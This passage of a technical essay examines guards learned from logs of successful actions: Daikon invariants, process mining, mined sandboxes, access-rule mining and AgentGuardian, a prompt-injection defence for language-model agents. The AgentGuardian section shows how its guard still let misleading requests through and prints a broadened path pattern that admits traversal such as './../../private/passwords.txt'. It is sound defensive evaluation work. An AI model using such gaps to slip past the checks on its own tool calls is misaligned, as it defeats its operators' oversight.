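Learning theorists have a precise version of the shop's goal, called learning from positive examples with one-sided error. The guard must never accept an unsafe case, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ it must refuse at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of safe cases from the log's source. The number of successes required may depend on $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, but the same number must be enough for any source.

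Some simple forms of numeric guard fail this test. Mordoch and colleagues use earlier results to show that no safe learner exists for preconditions made of two one-variable inequalities joined by "or". Suppose the safe rule has the form "below some amount, or before some day", and larger refunds in the log always come sooner after delivery. The log has €80 on day 2 and €40 on day 10, and a customer asks for €60 on day 6. The guard "under €60, or before day 6" accepts both logged refunds and refuses the new one. The learner can construct such a guard for every new refund that follows the pattern, however many refunds it has already seen, so it must refuse them all.

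The same negative result holds for a single linear inequality in two variables, such as "the refund must not exceed the price paid". If the safe cases lie on a circle, a straight line can separate any unlogged point on it from all the logged points, so the log never rules out a limit along that line. A sound learner must therefore refuse every new case.

The designer can often avoid the problem by adding a column. If the log records "price paid minus refund", the same rule becomes a limit on one number, and ranges on separate columns are learnable. This only works if the designer already suspects that the two numbers are related.

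### Tests in planning domains

Stern and Juba's original method learns each action on each object separately, so a model learned with eight blocks can't be used with nine. Juba and colleagues' version learns lifted actions, which have parameters, such as "load package $p$ onto truck $t$ at location $l$", so one successful loading provides evidence about every package. But this version assumes that preconditions involve only the action's own parameters. In the shop, a refund on order $o$ could depend on facts about $o$, but it could depend on the customer's other orders only if the designer recorded the relevant facts about them as facts about $o$.

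Juba and colleagues tested the method on twelve domains from the International Planning Competition. A planner with the true model solved generated problems, and SAM received the resulting steps one at a time until its model matched the true one. SAM needed one run in eleven domains and two in the twelfth, a car-parking puzzle. FAMA, a learner with no guarantee of soundness, also recovered every model, but never in fewer steps than SAM. On one floor-painting problem, FAMA needed 52 steps, while SAM needed 16.

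The results are very good, but the conditions were favourable. The true preconditions were conjunctions, the records were complete and error-free, and the experimenters could stop at the right moment because they could compare against the true model, which a shop would not have.

Numeric preconditions are harder to infer. Mordoch and colleagues extend SAM to them by taking the convex hull of the logged values, the smallest convex region that contains them all. Their first algorithm, N-SAM, forbids an action until the log contains enough independent examples of it, at least one more than the number of numeric variables. The improved version, N-SAM\*, permits an action after a single success, though initially only at the numeric values in that success. They tested both on ten domains, with up to 80 training runs in each.

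Neither algorithm accepted an unsafe application in the tests, but both rejected many safe ones. After all the training runs, the learned preconditions accepted 65% of the valid applications in an air-travel domain, 36% in a warehouse domain, 13% in a satellite domain and 3% in Minecraft. In a farming domain, N-SAM accepted 35% of the valid applications, while PlanMiner, which lacks the guarantee, accepted 90%. But only 57% of the applications PlanMiner accepted there were valid.

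A planner can sometimes work around a false refusal by choosing another route to its goal. With few training runs, models from N-SAM\* solved 75% of the test problems in the air-travel domain, while those from N-SAM solved none. PlanMiner mostly solved more problems than either in the warehouse, truck-driving and rover domains. But in a sailing domain its plans failed on all the test problems, although 90% of the applications it accepted were valid, perhaps because one invalid step is enough to ruin a plan. Plans from N-SAM and N-SAM\* never failed in this way. The tests don't show that caution is always better, since in the warehouse domain PlanMiner accepted every valid application and no invalid ones, though no one could have known beforehand from the log alone that it would.

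Some of the unnecessary preconditions have obvious causes. In the Minecraft domain, each run ended when the agent made a pogo stick, so every action in the log took place before it had one. The learner therefore required, for every action, that the agent not have a pogo stick. In the rover domain, the learner required a rover to carry soil-analysis equipment before it could transmit data about rocks. Other unnecessary preconditions are harmless. For example, requiring that a truck about to leave one location not already be at its destination rules out no actions, because this is always true.

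Rounding errors also weaken the numeric guarantee. A small error in a predicted state can grow over a long plan until the real state falls outside the true limits. Mordoch and colleagues restore the guarantee only for goals without numeric conditions, and only if the logged states lie inside those limits by a margin that grows with the plan's length.

Some actions also have effects that occur only in certain circumstances. Mordoch, Scala and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects*, give the example of a flu medicine that causes an allergic reaction in patients with a rare blood type. Their algorithm, Conditional-SAM, keeps a list of the circumstances that might trigger each effect. It permits an action when one of three things is true of each effect: the effect is already present, none of its possible triggers holds, or the effect has been seen before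 and all of its possible triggers hold. The algorithm can then predict the result without knowing which trigger is the real one.

The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the size of the trigger. For one action and ten facts, with the same 10% and 5% as before, their formula gives about 7,700 runs if a trigger is a single literal and about 103,000 if it can combine two. They also prove that no sound learner can avoid this exponential growth. The formula gives the worst case, but across six domains the learned models solved most of the test problems in most domains.

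This result matters for guards because many harmful side effects occur only in certain circumstances. A learner that must rule out every rare combination of facts will need a huge log, unless someone can say that each harmful side effect depends on at most one or two facts.

### Where the guarantee fails

The soundness proof assumes that the true guard has the permitted form. Suppose the shop lets customers keep cheap items, so a refund is safe if the item has been scanned back or the amount is at most €10. The log gains a successful €8 refund for an item that never came back. A learner that joins conditions with "and" deletes the scan requirement and widens the amount to between €8 and €80. It will then pay the €40 in case C. The log was correct and the learner followed its rules, but it could not express the real condition. If the designer had included "scanned back or at most €10" as a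 single condition, it would have held in all seven refunds and stayed in the guard.

The proof also requires the log to record every fact that safety depends on. The shop's log doesn't, so even the tightest guard that fits it accepts case D.

Mistakes in the log can be just as damaging, because the learner never restores a condition it has deleted. A single unscanned refund logged as a success removes the scan requirement, even if the shop later loses the money. A faulty scanner can have the same effect. If it fails to register 1% of returned items, and a clerk pays those refunds after checking the shelf, the chance that the learner drops the requirement within 299 refunds is about 95%. A longer log makes the tightest guard more useful and leaves it sound if the records are perfect, but if they contain occasional errors, it also makes the guard more likely to have lost an important condition.

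The shop could tolerate a few exceptions before deleting a condition, but it would need to know how many to expect. Juba and colleagues believe that SAM could handle independent random errors if every fact had the same error rate or if the learner knew each rate. Even then, they expect the guard to be sound only with high probability. They think a sound learner is impossible if the environment is partly random and the error rates are unknown and differ between facts. If 99% of successful refunds show a scan, the log can't show whether a scan is required and the sensor is unreliable, or whether a scan just usually accompanies a good refund.

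## Conditions mined from program runs and business processes

The tightest guard keeps every condition that the logged successes share, even irrelevant ones. More selective tools either report only conditions that are unlikely to be coincidences or look for the rule that best predicts what a person or program did next. Their designers mostly wanted to help people understand software and office procedures, but the output often looks like a guard, so people may be tempted to use it as one.

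### Likely invariants

Daikon is the best-known tool of the first kind. Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues (2001), in *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution*, presented it as a help for programmers who have to change undocumented code. Daikon reads the values that a program's variables had at chosen points, such as the start and end of each procedure. A property that held at the start of a procedure in every run is a likely precondition. The tool finds such properties in three steps:

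1. It fills in a list of templates, such as "$x$ is constant", "$x$ lies between $a$ and $b$" or "$x < y$", with every suitable variable or combination of variables.
2. It goes through the recorded values and discards each candidate at the first value that violates it.
3. It estimates how easily each remaining candidate could have held by chance, and prints those for which the chance is small.

The first two steps amount to the elimination method that Safe Action Model learning uses. The conditions that remain after step 2, joined by "and", form the tightest guard the templates can express. Step 3 then removes some of these conditions.

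In an early test with Daikon, the researchers took a textbook program that adds up the $N$ numbers in an array and ran it on 100 random arrays of 7 to 13 numbers each. Daikon printed that $N$ equals the length of the array, which the program relies on but the textbook did not state. It also printed that $N$ lies between 7 and 13, which was true only because of the arrays they had chosen. When they drew the arrays from a different distribution, the limits on $N$ disappeared and the output almost exactly matched the textbook's specification.

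*The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) gives a similar pair of conditions for a stack, a store from which a program removes the newest item first. No test run created a stack with a negative capacity or put an empty reference on one, and Daikon reported both facts. A negative capacity would make the program fail, but the absence of empty references was a result of the tests, not a requirement of the stack. The researchers could tell the two apart because they had the code.

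Neither paper treats such accidents as a serious fault. A line like "$x > 0$" is useful because it may show a programmer that no test has tried zero or a negative number. Many of the reported lines are also true in general. In experiments with Java programs, a static checker (a tool that analyses code without running it) could prove over 95% of them. The lines do less well as complete preconditions. *Program Structure Aware Precondition Generation* (Dinella, Lahiri and Naik, 2023) found Daikon's preconditions both sound and complete for only six of 39 methods.

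Successful runs can fail to show the effect of a guard that is already in the code. In another early experiment, two programmers used Daikon's output to extend a 563-line text-replacement program. The researchers had run the program on 100 of its 5,542 test cases. The output showed that two procedures had been called equally often, although the first was part of a check that controlled whether the program called the second. The check had therefore never stopped a call in those 100 runs, and the traces held no example of the situation it was meant to catch. Ernst and colleagues concluded that they needed to run more of the test cases.

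### Daikon's lines for the refund log

Daikon also accepts spreadsheets, so the shop could give it the six refunds directly. The output would depend on the chance test in step 3, which has a separate formula for each type of condition. For example, if a variable's values cover a range of $r$ whole numbers that includes zero, but none of $s$ recorded values is zero, the probability of this under an even spread is

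$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right)^s.$$

If that probability is small enough, Daikon prints "$x \neq 0$".

By default, Daikon prints only conditions that score above 0.99, according to the manual for version 5.8.22. The score for "$a < b$" after $n$ rows is $1 - 1/2^n$. In the shop's log, the number of days is always smaller than the amount in euros. Six rows give this odd condition a score of 0.984, so Daikon would not print it. One more refund of the same kind would raise the score to 0.992. Daikon would then print the condition, and a guard that included it would refuse a €5 refund on day 10. Users can prevent this mistake by telling Daikon that days and euros are unrelated quantities.

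The six amounts are also all multiples of five. Six whole numbers chosen at random would all leave the same remainder when divided by five only about once in 3,000 times, so the original version's chance test would rate this pattern as very unlikely to be a coincidence. The pattern probably does reflect the shop's prices, but it has no bearing on whether a refund is safe. The current version leaves this template off by default.

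Upper and lower limits need more evidence. The 2001 version of Daikon prints a limit if the values near it occur about as often as an even spread would predict, or if the extreme value occurs unusually often. Six different amounts are unlikely to meet either condition. Darke (2020), in *On generation of invariants of the form "var >= 0" by Daikon*, asked the tool's mailing list why Daikon had not printed two lower limits that held throughout her data. Michael Ernst replied that there were few distinct samples and that each limit had scored only 0.5.

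| Condition that holds in all six refunds | Would Daikon print it? | In the shop's true rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Item scanned = yes | if six identical values are enough | yes |
| Payment = card | if six identical values are enough | no |
| Amount is a multiple of 5 | only with the template switched on | no |
| Days < amount | no, the score is 0.984 | no |
| Days ≤ 14 | probably not | no, the limit is 30 |
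| Amount ≤ 80 | probably not | no |

"Paid by card" has the same support as "item scanned back", because each column contains a single value repeated six times. Swapping the two headings, and swapping "yes" with "card", would leave the log unchanged. A method that uses only the values must therefore give both conditions the same score, whatever its formula and however many such rows the log contains. Scoring one higher would require a successful voucher refund, a failure, or some understanding of what the headings mean.

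If Daikon prints only the first two lines and the shop uses them as a guard, the guard accepts cases A and B, refuses the missing item in case C, and wrongly refuses only the voucher purchase in case E. It also accepts case D, as the tightest guard does. The tightest guard wrongly refuses both B and E, so Daikon's selection does better on these five cases.

The new guard is an improvement, but it would also refund an item 200 days after delivery. Daikon suppresses poorly supported conditions so that programmers won't give up reading the list. Leaving out a doubtful limit is cautious in documentation but reckless in a guard, because a guard allows any action that no limit forbids. Ernst and colleagues warn that the threshold doesn't measure how likely a condition is to hold for all inputs. It is only used to choose which conditions are worth showing to a reader.

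### State machines with conditions on their transitions

A refund is usually one step in a longer procedure, and whether it is due can depend on what happened earlier. A finite-state machine can describe such a procedure, with a state for each stage and a transition for each event that leads to the next stage. An extended finite-state machine also attaches a condition on the data to each transition, and this condition has the form of a guard.

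In 2008 Lorenzoli, Mariani and Pezzè introduced GK-tail, which learns such machines from traces of calls between software components. It groups traces with the same sequence of calls, uses Daikon to find conditions on the data at each call, and arranges the sequences in a tree. Then it merges states from which the same events can follow over the next $k$ steps. Merging makes the machine smaller and lets it accept sequences that never appeared in the traces.

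Suppose the shop has two recorded sequences:

- request, scan, pay, close
- request, waive the scan, pay, audit, close

With $k = 1$, the stage after "scan" and the stage after "waive the scan" look identical because "pay" comes next in both. Merging them on event names alone produces a machine that also accepts "request, waive the scan, pay, close", which skips the audit. With $k = 2$, the two stages stay separate. Both machines accept both recorded sequences, so we can't tell from the successful runs which value of $k$ is right, even though the machine with $k = 1$ allows a supervisor to waive a scan with no later check.

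GK-tail can be stricter about merging states, since it can also compare the conditions on the data first. Its inventors showed that the combined machines capture links between data and the order of events that a set of data conditions and an ordinary state machine miss, even when used together. This is an advantage for a guard that has to consider earlier steps. But the conditions still come from Daikon, so the "pay" transition would require a card payment for the same poor reason as before.

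Walkinshaw, Taylor and Derrick later replaced the fixed templates with classifiers, programs that learn to assign cases to categories. For each type of event, a classifier learns to predict the next event from the recorded data. The method merges two states only if the resulting machine remains consistent with those predictions. They evaluated it on two quite different software systems using cross-validation, a machine-learning technique that involves learning from some of the traces and testing on the others.

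Cross-validation guards well against a machine that has merely memorised its traces. But it measures how well the machine predicts the program's behaviour, and the held-out traces have the same gaps as the rest of the log. If every request in the log led to a payment, a classifier that always predicts "pay" will get a perfect score.

### Decisions recorded in process logs

Companies keep similar records of orders, insurance claims and permit applications. Process mining reconstructs the usual procedure from these event logs, and decision mining looks for the rules behind its branches. Rozinat and van der Aalst described the basic method in 2006. It finds each point where a case can go more than one way, then trains a decision tree to predict which branch a case took, using the data recorded up to that point.

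Decision mining can therefore use refusals, which the shop's original log lacked, but it learns what the clerks decided. Suppose two branches of the shop each handle 100 requests, with the results below. Both branches refuse vouchers because their tills can't credit them.

| Requests | Scanned | Payment | Safe to pay? | Paid at branch 1 | Paid at branch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | yes | card | yes | 80 | 80 |
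| 10 | yes | voucher | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | no | card | no | 4 | 6 |

At branch 1, the most accurate rule on these columns is "pay if the item is scanned and the payment was by card". At branch 2, it is "pay if the payment was by card". Each rule correctly predicts 96 of its branch's 100 decisions. The first rule refuses all ten unsafe requests when used as a guard, while the second pays all ten. The clerks at the two branches made different decisions on only two customers, and the accuracy measure does not reflect that difference.

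A standard decision tree gives one answer for each combination of data, even where people made different decisions on the same data. In 2016 Mannhardt and colleagues proposed a method that allows the rules for different branches to overlap. It first learns a standard tree, then learns further rules from the cases the tree got wrong. In the shop example, it could show that clerks sometimes pay and sometimes refuse when a card customer's item hasn't been scanned.

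This describes the office more accurately. An overlap is also a useful warning to anyone building a guard, because it marks requests where the recorded data did not settle the decision. The clerks may have had reasons that the log doesn't contain, or they may have been inconsistent. Reading the overlap as permission to take either action would be a mistake, because the shop would then pay for the missing items.

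All of this assumes that someone recorded the refusals. A clerk who rejects a claim in an insurance system usually has to press a button, but a clerk who doubts a refund request can leave the email unanswered, ask a colleague, or wait for the customer to give up. The event log then contains no refusal, and often no request, so the procedure appears to have no branch at that point. A decision tree trained on this log has only one outcome to predict, so it tests no conditions and returns the guard "always".

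### Artificial negative events

In 2009, Goedertier and colleagues proposed a way to add negative examples to a log that records only what happened. At each position in a recorded sequence, their method checks the events that did not come next. If no comparable sequence in the log has a particular event at that position, the method inserts an artificial negative event, which marks the event as impossible there. A classifier then learns the preconditions of each event from the real and artificial events together.

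If all the shop's recorded sequences run "request, look up order, scan, pay, close", payment never comes directly after the order lookup. The method inserts a refusal to pay at that position, and the learner can correctly conclude that payment requires a scan, even though nobody recorded a refusal. By the same reasoning, the method also inserts a refusal to scan before the order lookup. The shop has no reason to forbid scanning first, and the clerks look up the order first only out of habit.

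The method assumes that the log is complete, meaning that everything permissible at a given position has happened there at least once in some comparable sequence. Few logs are complete when a procedure has many rare variations. Suppose there are 50 harmless variations, each of which occurs in one request out of 500. In a log of 299 requests, any one of them has a 55% chance of being absent, because $0.998^{299} \approx 0.55$. About 27 of the 50 would then be missing, and the method could mark them as impossible even though together they would make up more than 5% of future requests.

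Mistakes of this kind mainly cause false refusals, as they do with the tightest guard. But a classifier trained on artificial refusals lacks the tightest guard's proof of soundness, because it may give a few wrong answers in exchange for a simpler rule. The artificial events also can't help with case D, because its sequence and recorded data match those of an ordinary payment.

Artificial negative events are still a reasonable tool for reconstructing procedures from logs, their original purpose. A reconstruction that forbids a rare but harmless step is slightly wrong, and a reader can correct it. But an automatic refund program would apply the same error to every customer who needed that step.

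### Activation conditions for office routines

Robotic process automation applies these ideas in a way close to the shop's plan. In 2019, Bosco and colleagues published a method that searches a clerk's recorded actions for routines a program could take over. A routine qualifies if the clerk always carries it out when a certain condition holds and if earlier data determine the input to every step. The method compresses the recorded sequences into a state machine, then uses rule mining to find the "activation condition" that starts each routine. Leno and colleagues extended this work to logs not already divided into separate tasks.

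If the clerk copies a payment into the bank's form whenever a spreadsheet column contains "approved", the method can find exactly that condition. Automating the routine would then be fairly safe, because a person has already entered their judgement in the spreadsheet. Without such a column, rule mining will search for other data that happen to coincide with the clerk's decisions, as in the two branches above.

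An activation condition differs from one of Daikon's preconditions, and the difference matters for safety. Let $D$ be the set of situations in which the clerks pay, $S$ the safe set, and $A(g)$ the situations that a guard $g$ accepts. If the mined rules hold beyond the log, the two kinds of condition satisfy these relations:

$$\text{Daikon: } D \subseteq A(g) \qquad\qquad \text{activation condition: } A(g) \subseteq D.$$

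A sound guard needs $A(g) \subseteq S$. Suppose the clerks pay only when it is safe, so that $D \subseteq S$. An activation condition is then sound, because $A(g) \subseteq D \subseteq S$. Daikon's precondition accepts everything in $D$ and possibly much more, so it may be unsound. A rule about behaviour can therefore serve as a guard if people always act when the rule holds and act only when it is safe.

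Both requirements are hard to meet. In case D, a clerk who can't see the chargeback will pay, so $D$ extends outside $S$. To show that clerks always pay when a condition holds, the log must also include the requests they turned down. If it contains only payments, every activation condition passes the test, even "always", because the log has no request that a clerk didn't pay.

### Workflows compiled from agents' traces

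Language-model agents now produce the same type of log, with calls to software tools in place of clicks. El Yadouni and Li, whose TraceCompiler turns these logs into fixed workflows, first had to deal with unnecessary calls. In 56 recurring tasks from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, 51% of the calls in the median task were removable because they either looked something up in the apps' documentation or exactly repeated an earlier call. The figure is approximate, because an exact repeat can be a deliberate check that a change has taken effect.

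A workflow also needs to know which steps depend on which. On a collection of scripted travel dialogues with 15,775 known dependencies, they compared several ways of finding them:

| Rule for linking two steps | Share of its links that are real | Share of real links that it finds |
|---|---|---|
| One directly follows the other | 58% | 91% |
| One directly follows the other in many runs | 62% | 84% |
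| The later step uses a value that the earlier one produced | 93% | 94% |

The second rule is a frequency measure like those in some process-mining tools. Counting repetitions evidently adds little to order alone, because agents and clerks repeat their habits as consistently as the necessary steps. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the third rule also had markers showing where the same value reappeared. The third rule's good result also depends on linking each value to the most recent plausible source. With a random choice among the plausible sources, the share of real links fell to 40%.

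Tracing values is a clear improvement for reconstructing how data move through a task, but it can make safety checks look removable. If an agent looks up whether a chargeback is open, finds none, and pays the refund, no value from the lookup appears in the payment. TraceCompiler treats a lookup as removable if nothing in a later argument, a retained decision or the final answer can be traced to it, which can easily be true of a safety check that found no problem. The system has a separate label for steps that a policy requires, but showing that the label applies takes evidence other than data flow.

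Choices between branches raise the same difficulty as the clerks' decisions. In one AppWorld task, an agent had to request money through Venmo. In two of the three runs, it found the recipient in its Venmo friends list, and in the third it searched the phone's contacts. The traces don't show what determined the choice, so TraceCompiler leaves it to a language model at run time instead of inventing a rule such as "try the friends list first".

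In an earlier version of the paper, El Yadouni and Li claimed that the workflow needed both the phone's contacts and the friends list. They withdrew the claim after testing each route alone in the simulator, where the contacts were enough for all three tasks and the friends list was enough for only two. An agent had used the friends list twice although it wasn't necessary, and had twice left the contacts unopened when they would have worked.

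## Allow-lists learned from normal behaviour

Daikon and the process-mining tools describe what programs and clerks did, and someone then has to decide whether the description can serve as a guard. Computer security engineers set out to build guards from normal behaviour. They record a program while it is working properly, then write an allow-list that permits what they saw and blocks or reports everything else. Allow-lists are attractive because nobody has to foresee the attacks, since the list should stop anything the program hasn't done before.

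A list of exact records would be useless, because tomorrow's files, customers and amounts will differ from today's. Every practical method therefore ignores or generalises some details of the records, so it can allow a harmful action that differs from the recorded ones only in those details.

### Sequences of system calls

A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for example to open a file. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, recorded the system calls of sendmail, a program that delivers email and runs with high privileges. They ignored the arguments, so opening a mailbox and opening a password file counted as the same call. For each call, they noted which calls came one place later, two places later and so on, up to a distance of $k$. A pair of calls in a new trace is a mismatch if this record doesn't contain that pair at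 the same distance. A trace of $L$ calls contains $k(L-(k+1)/2)$ pairs. Their example trace has eight calls, so with $k=3$ it contains 18 pairs, and changing one call produces four mismatches, or 22% of the pairs.

The method generalises because it stores each pair separately. Suppose the shop has logged these three procedures:

- request, scan, pay
- request, waive the scan, audit, pay
- request, escalate, waive the scan, pay

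In the three runs, every waived scan came with either an audit or an escalation to a supervisor. But the method accepts "request, waive the scan, pay", which has neither, because each pair of actions in it occurred at the same distance in one of those runs. A larger $k$ would not help, because the new sequence is too short to contain pairs that are farther apart.

Forrest and colleagues trained the method on 112 messages they had written to cover as many normal uses of sendmail as possible. The messages produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 distinct entries for sequences of six calls, and almost no new entries appeared after the first 3,000 calls. To measure how permissive the record was, they estimated that it covered about one in two million of all possible call patterns. They admitted that this figure is somewhat misleading, because sendmail could never produce most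 of those patterns. A fairer comparison would be with everything sendmail could do, but that would require a detailed analysis of its source code.

They then traced several attacks and errors. The table gives the share of mismatches for sequences of six calls.

| Trace | Mismatches |
|---|---|
| Attack that appends a message to a protected file | 4.1% |
| Attack through an overlong log entry, four runs | 1.5% to 4.2% |
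| Attack on the printing program | 1.4% |
| Attack through an old mail alias | 0.3% |
| Two attacks that failed | 0.4% and 1.7% |
| Two addresses that forward mail to each other | 1.8% |

All of these differ from normal behaviour, which is a good result for such a simple method. But the percentage measures only how unusual a run is. The forwarding loop is an innocent mistake, yet it looks more abnormal than two of the successful attacks. A threshold low enough to catch the alias attack would also stop the loop.

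### Mined sandboxes

Writing 112 test messages by hand is slow. *Mining Sandboxes* (Jamrozik, von Styp-Rekowsky and Zeller, 2016) uses automatic test generation instead. A program explores an app and records which resources the app uses, and the sandbox then blocks all others. *Exploring the Use of Static and Dynamic Analysis to Improve the Performance* (2021) describes several test generators for Android apps. DroidMate moves through an app's screens more or less at random, DroidBot follows a model of the app, and Humanoid learns from the way people use apps.

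In *Mining Sandboxes*, a talk on the same idea, Zeller (2015) described a familiar weakness of testing: a program may later behave in ways that no test produced. A sandbox based on the tests blocks any such behaviour. If a calculator app never read the user's location during testing, the sandbox won't let it do so later, even if hidden code tries to.

In the version that *Scaling Up* (2025) describes, the sandbox is a list of sensitive functions that the app may call, such as those that read the user's contacts. It generalises by ignoring the circumstances of each call, so an app that read the contacts once during testing, to fill in a form, may read them again at any time and for any purpose. *Scaling Up* reports a general expectation that a test generator with better coverage will produce a more accurate sandbox. Better coverage does reduce false refusals, but further tests can only add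 functions to the list, so they can't narrow a permission that was too broad.

Later researchers have used mined sandboxes to identify malware. This tests for false acceptances more directly than counting permitted functions does. The approach still relies on the app doing nothing harmful during testing, because the sandbox will permit every function that the automatic tests trigger, and some of those may be harmful.

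### Access rules mined from logs

Companies have a similar problem when they decide which employees may use which files and systems. Under attribute-based access control, a rule grants permission based on facts about the person and the resource, such as "a doctor may read the records of patients on her ward". Xu and Stoller (2014), in *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs*, presented what they believed was the first algorithm for learning such rules from a log of who did what. They note that a log gives only a lower bound on the permissions people should have, because it omits the ones they haven't used. The learned rules must therefore grant some permissions that don't appear in the log, which Xu and Stoller call over-assignments.

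Their algorithm starts with a logged action, describes it with a specific rule, and then replaces specific values in the rule with relationships. In one example, the log has three entries: a professor added a score to the gradebook of a course she teaches, she read a score from it, and a student assistant on the course added a score. The algorithm produces the rule that anyone who teaches a course may add and read scores in its gradebook. This lets the assistant read scores, although the log never shows an assistant doing so. The algorithm had earlier rejected a different rule for granting that same permission. The final rule is correct because the university in the example does let assistants read scores, but the same three entries could have come from a university that forbids it.

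Xu and Stoller treat over-permission as a cost to weigh against others. Their score for a set of rules, where lower is better, is

$$\text{size of the rules} + w_o \times \frac{\text{over-assignments}}{\text{number of users}} + w_u \times \text{share of log entries refused}.$$

The user chooses the weights $w_o$ and $w_u$. Suppose a company has 1,000 users, and removing one condition shortens the rules by one unit. With $w_o = 1$, the removal improves the score as long as it adds fewer than 1,000 unlogged permissions. The score also counts every permission equally, so permission to read the canteen menu counts as much as permission to change salaries. Xu and Stoller let the user mark certain attributes as unremovable, because dropping them could grant inappropriate permissions when new people or files arrive. This is a sensible precaution, but it requires someone to know which attributes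 matter.

Averages over a log can also hide a rule that is too broad. The second branch's rule, "pay if the payment was by card", matches the clerks' decisions on 86 of 90 card requests, but on only six of the ten without a scan. When a log covers a small part of all possible requests, some groups like this may have only one or two entries. *Mining ABAC Rules from Sparse Logs* (Cotrini, Weghorn and Basin, 2018) addresses this problem with an algorithm called Rhapsody. It returns exactly the rules that are significant, reliable and succinct, which roughly means that they cover enough requests, aren't too permissive and aren't needlessly long. *Preventing privilege abuse using policy analysis and policy mining* (Cotrini Jimenez, 2019) shows that the other algorithms for mining such rules lacked this guarantee. The logs in this thesis also record refused requests, which Xu and Stoller's do not.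 Rhapsody's guarantee concerns how well the rules fit past decisions, which may have been wrong.

Language models aren't yet a reliable substitute for these algorithms. More and Sural (2025), in *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining*, asked versions of Gemini and ChatGPT to recover rules from randomly generated tables of permissions. The models did well on small systems, but their precision fell as the number of users and files grew, meaning a larger share of the permissions they granted were wrong. The tables included refusals as well as grants, so they contained much more information than a log of successes does.

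### AgentGuardian

Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGuardian*, combine several of these methods to control agents built on language models. They mainly want to stop prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a request or a file take over the agent. During a staging period, users give the agent only valid requests while the system logs its prompts, reasoning and tool calls. The system then builds a guard for each tool in four steps:

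1. It draws a graph of permitted tool orders. One tool may follow another if it did so directly in at least one logged run.
2. It converts each logged call into a list of 150 numbers and groups similar calls into clusters. Six of the numbers describe quantities such as message length and time of day, and the rest represent the agent's reasoning, the tool, its input and the result.
3. For each cluster, it takes the range of the recorded quantities. A call breaks a limit on length or duration only if it exceeds the recorded value more than twofold, while the permitted hours of the day have no such tolerance.
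4. It finds common beginnings and endings in each cluster's text inputs and drafts patterns from them. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then merges the drafts into a smaller set.

A call passes if its tool order is in the graph and it fits both the patterns and the ranges of at least one cluster:

$$\text{allow} = \text{order permitted} \wedge \bigvee_{k} \left(\text{text fits cluster } k \wedge \text{quantities fit cluster } k\right).$$

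The graph generalises in much the same way as the record of system calls. If two runs use the same tool, the graph allows the steps that followed it in one run to follow it in the other. Abaev and colleagues' example is stricter because it lists the full sequence of tools that may precede each call. In it, an agent lists the files in a folder, reads some of them and searches the internet. The agent may repeat the last two steps any number of times.

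The patterns generalise more freely. In the shop, the refund amount would be part of the tool's text input. A pattern that covers 20, 35, 50, 80, 15 and 60 might be "any two digits". That would allow a refund of €99, which is above the tightest guard's limit of €80.

Abaev and colleagues tested the system on a research assistant that summarises files and web pages and emails the result, and on an application that diagnoses computer faults. For each application, they generated 100 ordinary requests, used 60 for staging and 40 for testing, then added ten misleading requests.

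| | Research assistant | IT support | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading requests accepted | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 20 |
| Ordinary requests refused | 5 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 80 |
| Ordinary requests flagged after a model error | 4 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 6 of 80 |

The samples are small, so the false-acceptance rates are uncertain. Two acceptances out of 20 give a 95% interval from about 3% to 30%, and even the research assistant's result of no false acceptances is compatible with a rate of up to 26%. The calculation also assumes that the misleading requests are a fair sample of what attackers would try. The printed examples for the research assistant include malformed email addresses such as "gracewilson@@mail" and a request about the year 2028, which an ordinary format check would catch without any learning. The examples for the IT application, where both accepted requests occurred, are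 harder because they add a command, such as an instruction to list all the users on the network, to a normal complaint.

In the six model errors, the agent invented a file name or proposed an irrelevant tool. Abaev and colleagues count these separately because the guard correctly rejected them. A user would still have seen 14 of 80 ordinary requests fail. Of the eight refusals, four involved unusually long inputs or processing times, and four involved an order of steps that hadn't occurred during staging.

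### Two faults in the learned patterns

Abaev and colleagues also built patterns from smaller samples. Patterns built from ten requests accepted practically any text, while those built from 60 were much stricter. They see this as support for their principle of "tightening the belt", and it does show that more data helped. But it is worrying that AgentGuardian's patterns start wide and narrow later, because a lack of data then causes false acceptances, whereas with the tightest guard it causes false refusals. A tool that the agent rarely uses during staging could end up with the most permissive guard, and rarely used tools may well include the dangerous ones.

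The other fault is in the paper's own example of a finished rule, which controls the files that the research assistant may read. The permitted file path must fit this pattern:

`\./(Cars/[^\s]*|AI/ai\-[^\s]*\-2025|[^\s]*)\.txt`

The pattern is broader than described in its caption. According to the caption, it limits the agent to text files in the folders "Cars" and "AI", and files in "AI" must also start with "ai" and end with "-2025". But the vertical bars separate alternatives, and the last alternative is just `[^\s]*`, which matches any run of characters without a space, including slashes and full stops. It covers everything that the first two cover, so the whole pattern is equivalent to `\./[^\s]*\.txt`.

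| File path | Caption | Printed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| `./Cars/engines.txt` | allowed | accepts |
| `./AI/ai-agents-2025.txt` | allowed | accepts |
| `./AI/notes-2019.txt` | forbidden | accepts |
| `./Finance/salaries.txt` | forbidden | accepts |
| `./../../private/passwords.txt` | forbidden | accepts |
| `C:\Program Files\plan.txt` | forbidden | refuses |

The fifth path uses two dots to move up a folder, so the pattern even lets the agent leave its own directory. The sixth resembles the misleading test request that named the folder `C:\Program Files`. The pattern rejects this path because it doesn't begin with `./`, so a test like this would pass without revealing the fault.

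The error may be confined to the printed example. Abaev and colleagues report that the guard flagged every invented file name, yet the printed pattern would accept an invented name such as `./AI/robots-2025.txt`. Either the experiment used a different pattern, or the invented names contained spaces or had another ending, or a different check caught them. Still, the paper uses this rule to illustrate the method and describes it as much stricter than it is. A redundant alternative is easy to miss even in a single line, and a company with hundreds of learned rules would probably miss many more. Testing each rule on a few paths it should reject would have exposed the problem quickly.

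### Harm within normal behaviour

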